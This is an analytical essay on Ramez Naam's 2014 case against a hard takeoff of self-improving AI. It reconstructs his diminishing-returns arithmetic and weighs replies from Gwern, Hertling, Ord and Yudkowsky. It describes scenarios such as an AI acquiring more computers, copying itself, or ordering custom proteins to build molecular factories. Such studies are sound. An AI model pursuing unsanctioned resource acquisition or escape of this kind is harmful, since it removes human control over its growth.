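# Ramez Naam's "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears" and diminishing returns to self-improvement

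## What Naam argued and what he was answering

In his 2014 essay *The Singularity is Further than it Appears*, Ramez Naam argues against the singularity, the idea that an artificial intelligence could very quickly raise itself from roughly human ability to something vastly beyond it. Naam is a Cairo-born American technologist and science fiction writer. He worked as a computer scientist at Microsoft for 13 years and wrote the Nexus novels, which feature neural implants and uploaded brains. He also taught at Singularity University, and he begins the essay by saying that people therefore assume he believes in the singularity.

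In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps design a better system, which then does the same. Some writers expect this process to lead to a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within minutes, days or weeks. Naam thought this was almost certainly wrong. He assumed that difficulty is superlinear, meaning that designing a mind twice as intelligent takes more than twice the work. If so, the work grows faster than the AI's ability to do it, and self-improvement slows down instead of producing a hard takeoff.

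### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. His definition implies that the machine would be a better designer than people, but the explosion does not follow as easily, because Good had no premise about how much harder each new machine is to design than the one before.

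Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to be much more rapid once such intelligence drove it, and saw no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection has to try things out in the world, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" cases in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

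Naam singled out the sentence about shrinking time scales. If each generation takes less time than the last, an AI eventually redesigns itself in less than a second, then in less than a microsecond. Vinge had given no positive argument that the intervals would shrink. He had said only that he could see no obstacle, and Naam's essay proposes one. Vinge had come close to it himself. He allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. There might then be no Singularity, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work it needed.

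### The essay and its versions

Naam published the essay as a guest post on Charlie's Diary, the blog of the British novelist Charlie Stross. It was online by 15 February 2014, when SelfAwarePatterns quoted its opening in *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014). Naam gave the mathematics in a second guest post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye". Gwern quotes passages from both posts in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a long rebuttal. In the second post, Naam wrote that the difficulty of building a mind might rise exponentially with its intelligence, or "merely" with the cube or the square of its intelligence.

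Later in 2014 the journalist Erik Sofge described Naam in *Popular Science* as a "Singularity skeptic". That prompted the futurist George Dvorsky to invite him to a written debate on the website io9, which ran as Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*

Naam later put an updated version of the essay on his own site. He corrected the arithmetic of the successor calculation (in the original blog version, the new AI came out only 70% as intelligent as its maker) and added a reader's graph from the second post. He also changed the opening question from whether the Singularity was imminent to whether AI is a threat. He answers "Not anytime soon," because he sees little incentive to work on strong AI and thinks even a strong AI would be unlikely to have a hard takeoff.

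### No hard takeoff, even with strong AI

That short answer contains two independent conclusions. One is that strong AI would not take off even if somebody built it. Naam's main reason was that the difficulty of creating intelligence grows superlinearly with the level of intelligence, and he drew an analogy with computational chemistry. He also pointed out that corporations such as Intel already apply superhuman collective intelligence to improving their own tools, without any sudden takeoff.

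Naam also argued that the first AI smarter than a human would still be far less smart than all the people who contributed to it combined. He put their number at tens of thousands, if not hundreds of thousands, counting those behind the chips, the photolithography and the metallurgy. He thought such an AI might get some good job offers but would not take over the world.

William Hertling, another science fiction writer, replied in the same year. He agreed that there would be no hard takeoff and gave another reason, the time needed for testing. Suppose the first AI runs on 10,000 computers and wants to try 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea needs 10 hours of training and two hours of tests, one round of improvement takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. Running the trials in parallel would require many more sets of 10,000 computers.

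Hertling rejected the point about the team because software can be copied. He guessed that perhaps a few thousand people play chess very strongly, while millions of computers can run a program that beats them all. By Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months, an AI that fills 10,000 computers would fit on 100 after ten years and on one after twenty. He called this a soft takeoff, in which a single AI becomes a civilisation of AIs in twenty years without an intelligence explosion. Naam's comparison therefore holds for the first copy but weakens with each additional one. Copying has also turned out to be quicker than Hertling supposed, since anyone can now download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, within months of the best closed systems.

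### Why Naam thought strong AI was far off

The essay's other conclusion is a forecast that building a mind in software or copying an existing one would be harder than the enthusiasts projected. Naam thought machine minds were possible, because brains are matter and other matter could do what they do.

Naam's first objection was that nobody knew how to build a sentient machine. Decades of AI theory had produced nothing that resembled sentience, and although he found his friend Ben Goertzel's approach promising, he wanted to see it work first. He also argued that companies had no reason to try. Google Search, IBM's quiz-winning Watson and Google's self-driving car were all useful without being any closer to sentience than a chess computer. Customers would not want a car that has opinions about where to drive or asks for a raise, and a company would be paying for a research project of unknown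 length with no obvious outcome. Finally, he expected ethical concerns to slow research "tremendously", because investors and universities would hesitate if switching off a sentient machine might be murder and the machine might ask for privacy or the vote.

The essay's longest discussion is of uploading, which means copying a particular brain into a computer. Much of it comes from an afterword to Naam's novel *Crux*. Naam saw computing power as the smaller obstacle. He cited a simulation, which he credited to IBM's Blue Brain project, of 1.6 billion neurons, roughly a cat's brain, that ran about 600 times slower than real time. A human brain has about 60 times as many neurons, so simulating one in real time would take around 37,500 times the computing power that simulation used. Naam assumed that computing power grows a hundredfold per decade. At that rate the increase would take about 23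 years, which fits his estimate of 2035 to 2040.

Getting the wiring diagram is harder. The best non-invasive scanners could resolve nothing smaller than about 10,000 neurons, and Naam saw no prospect of imaging single synapses that way within a century. Electron microscopes can image them, but only after someone has filled the brain with plastic and cut it into slices 30 nanometres thick, which kills the patient. The copy might still be wrong, because the simulated neurons had no receptors for drugs or neurotransmitters, and the model left out the glial cells and electric fields that also affect how neurons fire. Naam conceded that these omissions may not matter, since engineers simulate bridges well without simulating every molecule, but he still preferred that someone else be uploaded first.

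### Sentience and capability

The weak point in the forecast is the meaning of "strong AI". Naam had in mind "sentient, self-aware, self-motivated" intelligences with reasoning ability at or above the human level. That description joins two properties, and nearly all of his evidence about incentives and ethics concerns sentience. Recursive self-improvement needs only the reasoning. Good's definition mentions intellectual activities and nothing about feeling, so a machine that designs better machines would satisfy it whether or not it is aware of anything. (Vinge is partly to blame for the confusion, as the first of his routes to the Singularity was computers that are "awake".)

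Naam's own example of an AI secretary counts against his argument. He wrote that people once wrongly imagined a machine would have to be sentient to play chess, prove theorems or recognise speech. He expected that a secretary able to follow complex instructions and deal with others on its owner's behalf would not need to be sentient either. It could be "all artifice", and customers would probably prefer that. But if a secretary can be artifice, perhaps an AI researcher can be too, and then the lack of incentive to build sentient machines and the ethical problems of doing so would not prevent a self-improving one.

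Dvorsky pressed this objection in the io9 debate, arguing that narrow but powerful systems could transform the world or make a colossal mistake without sentience or human-like general reasoning. By then Naam had reworded his claim to say that most AI work had nothing to do with minds capable of "general reasoning". This is a better statement of the forecast because it drops sentience, and it is much easier to test. Naam responded to the takeoff argument itself by saying that many interesting computational problems require exponentially more computing power for roughly linear progress.

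Hertling challenged the claim about incentives. Some of his evidence was poor. He counted the American BRAIN project and Europe's Human Brain Project as funding for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with a human's breadth of ability), although both were chiefly neuroscience programmes. He also reported that more than half of a conference audience raised their hands when he asked who would want the android Data from *Star Trek* as a friend. His argument about useful work was stronger. A customer service agent has to please the customer while keeping costs down, and a self-driving car should look for a faster route without being asked. Buyers want this initiative, and Hertling thought it required "something like opinions and sentience". One can doubt that it requires sentience and still accept that the market rewards systems that pursue goals.

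On ethics, Hertling observed that moral problems had not stopped anyone from building nuclear bombs. Two decades earlier, Vinge had made the underlying argument that every advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that banning it only ensures someone else will develop it first.

### The forecast in 2026

Events have undercut Naam's argument about incentives. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, which makes recursive self-improvement a business goal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the goal to a 3D printer that prints a finer print head for itself without outside technology. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) believes this could happen within two years.

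Some of the best evidence comes from Naam's own recent talks. In *Two Hours of AI Optimism*, his outline for a March 2026 talk, he puts capital spending on AI at about $650 billion a year and revenue at about a tenth of that. The largest cloud companies were spending 60 to 90% of their free cash flow on AI. In 2014 he had asked why anyone would pay for an epic project with no obvious outcome. He also says in the outline that AI writes nearly all of Anthropic's code.

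The 2014 argument may survive if read strictly as a forecast about sentience, since a company can want automated researchers without wanting machines that feel. Naam was also right about the secretary. Assistants that carry out complex instructions are now ordinary products, and their makers did not have to settle whether they are sentient. But the inference from "no demand for sentience" to "very little strong AI work" has failed. The takeoff conclusion never rested on that inference, and no hard takeoff has occurred.

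### Naam's position now

Naam still thinks recursive self-improvement is unlikely to run away, though partly for new reasons. He gave his current view in a talk at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico, recorded as *Contrarian Views on the State of AI* (2026), and wrote it up in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*. He expects AI to keep improving, with "no wall in sight", but argues that AGI is not here because current models lack core human capabilities. He thinks more scale is unlikely to produce superintelligence without algorithmic breakthroughs. He now sees "incredible incentives" where in 2014 he saw a "huge lack of incentive". He also keeps a milder version of his argument about superlinear difficulty, in which the problems get harder but cleverer and better-funded efforts keep making progress.

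He also argues from competition. In the twelve months before he wrote, the lead in model capability changed hands 14 times among four companies, and no company had shown that it could turn a lead into faster progress. If self-improvement were already compounding, one would expect the leader to pull away. This is reasonable evidence against a runaway at a single company, but much weaker evidence against one across the whole field, because four rivals that automate their research at about the same pace could all accelerate and still keep overtaking one another.

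The March outline makes the more technical case. A runaway loop requires each round to yield more intelligence than went into it, and Naam sees no evidence of that. He thinks intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount. He also expects money and training data to run short. Yet he opened the same talk by saying that AI capability doubles about every seven months. A quantity can't both double at regular intervals and rise in a straight line, so the two statements must rest on different measures of capability, and how far returns seem to diminish depends partly on the measure chosen. Naam also claims in the outline that AI fails on novel problems, which was too sweeping even then and is harder to defend after the year's results in mathematics.

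Those results moved the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the opposite direction. At the start of 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030, the last year of Vinge's window, and thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months. Naam had restated his scepticism in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post for the economist Noah Smith, who had persuaded him to write it after a long private debate. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's claim as "no explosion is imminent". Smith has come to doubt that AI safety discussions should depend on the question.

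## The arithmetic of an AI that designs its successor

Naam's claim that self-improvement would slow down rests on a short calculation. In the version on his site, he supposes that designing intelligence is an N² problem, one whose difficulty grows with the square of its size, by analogy with the fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19%, and the series would level off at "an overall doubling" of the first AI's intelligence. Naam gives these results without showing the steps between them.

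### Baumbart's graph

Paul Baumbart, a reader of the blog, plotted how an AI's intelligence would change under several assumptions about difficulty, and Naam used the graph in his second post. The caption, which Gwern reproduces, defines intelligence as "ability to do A.I. R&D" and assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, a mind of intelligence 2 is four times as hard to develop as one of intelligence 1. The formula below is reconstructed from that caption and may differ from Baumbart's spreadsheet, but it gives Naam's figures.

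Let designing a mind of intelligence I take I^p units of work, where p is the difficulty exponent. A mind of intelligence 2 then takes 2^p units. A designer of intelligence 1 can build one in a single generation, so 2^p is the amount of work it does in that time. Because intelligence here means research ability, a designer of intelligence I does I times as much, or I × 2^p. Its successor is the mind which that much work pays for:

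next intelligence = 2 × I^(1/p)

With p = 2, each mind has twice the square root of its designer's intelligence. Starting from a human team at 1, the sequence runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4. The step from 2 to 2.83 is Naam's 40% gain (more exactly, 41%), the step to 3.36 is his 19%, and the next is 9%. The limit is 4 because twice the square root of 4 is 4, so the successors of an AI that starts at 2 never exceed twice its intelligence.

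Naam also considered exponential difficulty, which he described as the bottom line on the graph. If a mind of intelligence I takes e^I units of work to design, the same reasoning gives its successor an intelligence of 2 + ln I, and the sequence settles at about 3.15. Cubic difficulty has a slightly lower limit, 2.83, because e^I rises less steeply than I³ until I reaches 3. In this model, the AI stalls within a small multiple of its starting intelligence whether the difficulty is exponential, cubic or quadratic.

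### The 70% version and the copying objection

The original post's figure of 70% for the successor is almost certainly the square root of 2 divided by 2, or 0.71. An AI of intelligence 2 does twice as much work as the team did, and when p = 2, twice the work produces 1.41 times the intelligence. The mistake was to apply that factor to the team's intelligence of 1, which gives a successor of 1.41. The team's work had already produced an AI of intelligence 2, so the factor should apply to 2, which gives 2.83.

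Gwern objected that design could not literally work as the post described, because an AI could easily copy itself to produce a successor 100% as intelligent. This is a good objection to the 70% figure, but it doesn't apply to the corrected numbers. With those, every mind below the ceiling designs something more intelligent than itself, and a mind at the ceiling designs its equal, which is all that copying would achieve.

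The problem returns for an AI that begins above the ceiling. With p = 2, a designer of intelligence 9 would produce a successor of intelligence 6, so it would do better to copy itself. The formula gives this odd result because every designer starts from scratch instead of using the work that went into building it.

### How high the ceiling is

After n generations, intelligence is 2 raised to the sum of the first n terms of 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + .... If p is above 1, that sum approaches p/(p − 1), so intelligence approaches a limit of 2^(p/(p − 1)). If p is exactly 1, the sum grows without limit and intelligence doubles every generation.

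| Difficulty exponent p | Intelligence after ten generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | none |
| 1.01 | about 758 | about 2.5 × 10^30 |
| 1.1 | about 108 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 2 | just under 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Naam wrote that there is no takeoff unless difficulty scales linearly "or very close to linearly", and the table shows how much the outcome depends on what counts as "very close". An exponent of 1.1 is superlinear and does impose a ceiling, but at 2,048 times the ability of the original team, and ten generations produce a 108-fold gain. Whether that would feel like a hard takeoff depends on how long a generation lasts. Ten generations would take less than a year at a month each, but 14 years at the 1.4 years that Hertling estimated for a round of testing.

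A mind at the ceiling of 4 could still do the design work of four teams like the one that built the first AI, because the unit is that whole team's research ability. Naam expected less of the first smarter-than-human AI, which he thought would fall far short of its builders combined. Gwern points out that neither Good nor Vinge required intelligence to increase forever. Just as a train is a runaway once its operators lose control of it, the improvements only have to end somewhere above human level.

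Gwern adds that small advantages compound when an agent makes many decisions. In 2016 the best chess program's rating implied an expected score of about 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. A limit on an AI's ability is therefore a poor guide to how much it could achieve.

### Letting the work accumulate

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that each AI designs its successor from scratch, whereas engineers usually improve what they already have. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" both for an AI that takes its own files as input and improves them and for one that builds an entirely new system. Even a new system would normally inherit its predecessor's tools and research findings.

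Suppose, then, that I^p is the total work ever done to reach intelligence I, and that each generation adds to that total. An AI adds work at a rate proportional to its intelligence. Since the total is proportional to I^p, its rate of increase is proportional to I^(p − 1) × dI/dt. Setting this proportional to I gives

dI/dt ∝ I^(2 − p)

With p = 2, the right-hand side is a constant, so intelligence grows in a straight line without a ceiling. Suppose instead that improvement comes in separate generations, that a mind of intelligence 1 embodies one unit of work, and that its designer adds the three units needed to reach 2. An AI of intelligence 2 then adds six units, for a total of ten, which gives its successor an intelligence of 3.16, the square root of ten. The next three generations reach 4.41, 5.72 and 7.06. Intelligence passes the earlier ceiling in the third generation and keeps rising,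 eventually by nearly 1.5 per generation. The percentage gains still shrink, from 100% to 58%, 40%, 30% and 23%.

With p = 3, intelligence eventually grows with the square root of time, and with p = 1.5 it grows with the square. With p = 1.1 it grows with the tenth power, so doubling the elapsed time multiplies intelligence about a thousandfold. In all three cases each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential, which requires p = 1. If difficulty rises exponentially, intelligence grows most slowly of all, roughly with the logarithm of time, but still without an upper limit.

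A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, considers a related case. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. The post reasonably takes this as grounds to doubt Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, though intelligence growing this way would still eventually pass any fixed level.

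Giving each designer more time has much the same effect as letting work accumulate. Gwern notes that Naam's relationship can also be stated as each doubling of intelligence needing more computation than the last, rather than as a fixed amount of computation producing a smaller gain. With p = 2, a designer of intelligence 2 that starts from scratch needs two generations' worth of time to build a mind of intelligence 4, which then needs four to build a mind of intelligence 8. The time needed doubles each time intelligence does, so growth is again linear. The ceiling therefore comes from requiring every designer to start from scratch and finish within the same fixed period. Without that requirement, the slowdown remains as long as p is above 1.

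Ord makes the same point about the power-law models that economists use, noting in a footnote to the paper that diminishing returns of this kind cannot by themselves halt growth. He thinks this is just a by-product of the simple equation, and that more flexible equations easily produce a plateau. An AI might run out of useful training data, for example, or reach the best design that silicon chips or neural networks allow. These are possible reasons to expect a ceiling, but they are separate from Naam's argument about difficulty.

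### More computers and more copies

Naam's formula also gives every generation the same resources. Gwern thinks this might suit an AI that can never leave a single computer, but not one that can buy or build more of them. If every generation has R times as much computing power, and the work done rises in proportion, the ceiling rises by a factor of R^(1/(p − 1)). For p = 2, ten times the computing power raises the ceiling from 4 to 40. For p = 1.1, doubling the computing power raises it about a thousandfold.

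A one-off increase in resources only raises the ceiling. The result changes if more intelligent AIs also obtain more computers, whether by earning money or by designing better chips. If resources rise in proportion to intelligence, then at p = 2 the gains in both exactly offset the added difficulty, and intelligence doubles every generation. Naam's quadratic example therefore avoids a runaway only while the AI's share of the world's computing does not grow with its intelligence.

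The copying that Hertling expected has a similar effect. Once his AI fits on a single computer, the 10,000 original machines could run 10,000 copies, or one AI could run up to 10,000 times faster. If the copies' work added up, the ceiling for p = 2 would rise to 40,000. It probably wouldn't fully add up, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If 10,000 copies did only as much useful work as 100, the ceiling would be 400. Gwern's version of the objection does not require any AI to exceed human ability. If millions or billions of human-level minds could run on ordinary phones, their number alone might transform the world.

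Naam had partly anticipated this. In the passage that Gwern quotes from the second post, he warned that the curves leave out new hardware that arrives over time and the general speed-up from Moore's law, for as long as that continues. He said they do include any hardware that the AI designs for itself. The warning is fair, but the second claim is harder to accept because nothing in the caption's rules represents hardware. The curves include the benefits of AI-designed hardware only if the assumed difficulty already allows for them.

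Hardware growth from outside the AI need not produce a hard takeoff either. With p = 2 and computing power that doubles every 18 months, the ceiling also doubles every 18 months. Intelligence would then grow exponentially with hardware, at a pace set by the chip industry. This is close to Hertling's soft takeoff.

### Generation time

Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asks what the most explosive growth would require. He starts from the equation economists commonly use for such feedback, in which a capability grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself. A power of 1 gives exponential growth. With any higher power, the capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. In the cumulative version of Naam's model, the power is 2 − p, so singular growth requires p to be below 1.

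Recent models of AI research can reach a power above 1 through copying. They track how efficiently software uses computing resources instead of how intelligent it is. When an AI researcher becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it. Growth is singular if the benefit of the extra researchers, after allowing for duplicated work, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists have tried to measure that balance. Ord calls this growth through copying a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound because AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

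Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can describe part of a process well and then fail. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives an example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two millennia of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a month after the 2026 paper appeared.

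Ord's main addition is the generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. The continuous equation assumes that each improvement feeds back immediately, but real improvements come in rounds. Suppose a capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. Under the continuous equation, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the same rule applies once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the capability stays finite at every date because, with a fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds can happen by then and each adds a finite amount.

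Reaching infinity in finite time therefore requires rounds that shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers take two years to double computing speed and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The rounds last two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them fit within four years. The gain from each round can even shrink, as long as the gains add up to an unlimited total.

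Both requirements bear on the dispute between Vinge and Naam. Vinge's "still-shorter time scale" refers to the time each generation takes, while Naam calculates the gain per generation. If Naam's ceiling is real, the gains add up to a limited total, and intelligence could not exceed it however short the generations became. If there is no ceiling, someone who expects a literal singularity still has to explain how generations could become short enough to produce one.

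Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they could. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such quick improvements to run out if the model itself does not change. Hertling's 1.4 years of testing is another delay that more intelligence might shorten but not remove.

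A minimum generation time still leaves room for a period of faster-than-exponential growth. Ord describes one plausible course:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. AI approaches some upper limit, and growth levels off.

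This course assumes that each round multiplies capability by a constant factor. Naam rejects this assumption, because the factor shrinks when p is above 1 and generations have a fixed length. Ord's analysis cannot settle which view is right, but it does show that a rising growth rate would be poor evidence of a coming singularity. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after is faster than exponential, but this pattern can continue indefinitely without reaching infinity. Ord also warns that, without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

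Ord does not think this makes self-improvement safe. Suppose that automation makes research ten times faster and never accelerates it again. The curve would keep its shape, with no explosion, but each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in ten. Safety research and public institutions might not speed up to match. Each new model would also be a larger jump from the one before, leaving fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much bigger lead in capability. This constant speed-up is compatible with all of Naam's arithmetic, including p = 2.

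## Is designing a better mind a superlinear problem?

This arithmetic takes the difficulty exponent p as given. Naam's conclusion is therefore only as strong as his case that p is well above 1, which rested mainly on an analogy with chemistry.

### The chemistry analogy

To model a molecule exactly, a chemist has to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Naam wrote that this is so intractable for more than a few electrons that nobody bothers. Chemists use approximations instead. Even the fastest, which are also the least accurate, need computing time that grows as N², where N is the size of the system. Naam estimated that a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s. Yet protein folding, the behaviour of drugs in the body and the design of new materials were still hard problems in 2014.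 He concluded that most interesting problems are far worse than linear, and suggested that designing intelligence might be one of them.

This history is a poor guide to the exponent. If the computation required grows as N², a trillion times the computing power can handle a molecule a million times as large, which is substantial progress. If it doubles with every added electron, the same trillionfold increase allows only about 40 more electrons. Chemistry stayed hard largely because exact answers take so much computation and quick ones are unreliable, and neither fact is a reason to choose p = 2 for minds.

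The analogy also has a gap, because N measures the size of a molecule, while p has to be defined in terms of intelligence. Suppose designing a mind of size N takes N² units of work. How difficulty grows with intelligence then depends on how intelligence grows with size. If intelligence is proportional to size, p is 2, as Naam assumed. If it grows with the square of size, p is 1 and the slowdown disappears. If it grows only with the logarithm of size, difficulty grows exponentially with intelligence.

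The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, N, times the amount of training data, so it grows as N² when developers increase both in step. That happens to match Naam's exponent, but it does not measure how much research ability a model gains when N doubles. It also describes the work of applying a known training method, whereas p describes the work of finding a better one.

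### Worst cases and shortcuts

Naam's examples of exponentially difficult problems included some cases of protein folding and the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Gwern replies that such results usually concern methods guaranteed to find the best answer to every instance, including the worst. Practical tasks rarely require that guarantee. People have solved travelling salesman problems of up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Specialising or changing the task also helps. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can manage well if there are barcodes on the floor.

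Protein folding turned out to have a shortcut of this kind. Even in simplified models, finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoided that problem because it only had to work on proteins that evolution had produced, which mostly fold reliably, and it could predict the final shape without simulating how the chain gets there. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it compared each new protein with related ones from other species. In a blind contest in 2020, it predicted most structures about as accurately as experiments could. The shortcut depended on the decades that experimenters had spent collecting those 170,000 structures.

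Examples like these weaken Naam's exponential case more than his quadratic one, which already allows for approximation because the approximate methods scale as N². Gwern shows that a problem's complexity class is weak evidence about p, which leaves p unknown rather than low. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that any such limit might well apply to human brains too. To outdo people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than ours, not quick solutions to every hard problem.

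### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gwern also warned that some hardness results rest on unproved conjectures that might be false. One of the most important was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found without human input.

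The expression 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, as in 2^√n. With 10,000 variables, that running time is 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000, which is far fewer but still too many to be practical. The P versus NP question, which remains open, amounts to whether 3-SAT has an algorithm whose running time is at most a fixed power of n.

Naam mainly loses support for one example, because the standard argument that the travelling salesman problem takes exponential time assumed the hypothesis. His quadratic case is unaffected, since N² is not exponential. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish his broader argument. It would rule out a fast method that works on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but nobody has shown that improving an AI requires one.

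### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

A year before Naam's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the central question is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. Without that dependence, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

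Yudkowsky calls the case where k is below 1 an "intelligence fizzle", in which exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains. He thinks human evolution counts against it. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer. He accepts that named fossils are arbitrary markers, but says that brain size also grew linearly or somewhat faster over time.

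His other evidence is that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better wiring had run into steeply diminishing returns, evolution could have kept the same abilities and saved energy with a smaller brain. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the extra thinking must still have been worth the energy.

Natural selection worked on hominids from outside, at what Yudkowsky treats as a roughly steady rate. If steady work brings steady gains in intelligence, the total work is proportional to the intelligence reached, so p = 1. If the gains speed up, p is somewhat below 1. An AI that did the same work on itself would work faster as it improved, so its growth would be exponential or faster.

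The assumption of a steady rate is the weak point. Yudkowsky concedes that selection for intelligence probably intensified as hominids came to compete more with their wits, but argues that the benefit of each mutation cannot have fallen very far. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and mutations with much smaller benefits nearly always disappear. This is decent evidence against exponential difficulty, but it cannot determine the exponent. If intelligence quadrupled, as brain size did, the total work would have to quadruple for p = 1 and rise sixteenfold for p = 2. Stronger selection could account for the difference, and we cannot tell from fossils how strong it was.

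### Does human research history apply to AI?

Yudkowsky responds to examples like Naam's Intel by arguing that the people's brains stayed the same. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite how it learns. An AI could do all of these things to itself.

He illustrates this with Moore's law. If the engineers ran on the chips they design, each doubling of computing speed would take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not believe that number, but he does think research should go substantially faster when researchers can use its results to speed themselves up.

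He also thinks human research is very inefficient. Most people are not scientists, and those who are spend years at school learning what others already know. They sleep, share ideas through slow speech and lose good work to bureaucracy. He suspects that the average researcher's contribution falls about as fast as institutions can add new researchers. If so, the disappointing returns to larger research budgets are partly due to how humans organise research, and an AI might avoid that problem.

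David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects that argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he compares research to fishing in a pond. The easy fish are caught first, so ideas become harder to find for machines as well. He grants that AI is better at keeping track of large bodies of knowledge. Both effects could be real, and we can't separate them using human history alone. An AI that wasted less effort might start far ahead of human researchers, but p could still be above 1.

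One milestone in Yudkowsky's hard takeoff scenario has been easier to test. In that scenario, the AI becomes clever enough to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular factories. AlphaFold 2, a specialised program, achieved the first step, but no molecular factories followed. Protein prediction was easier than Naam's list implied, and it gave far less power than Yudkowsky's scenario required.

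### Bostrom's equation

Chapter 4 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an equation that makes these positions comparable:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. It comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects a "crossover" when the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, any gain in its ability also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

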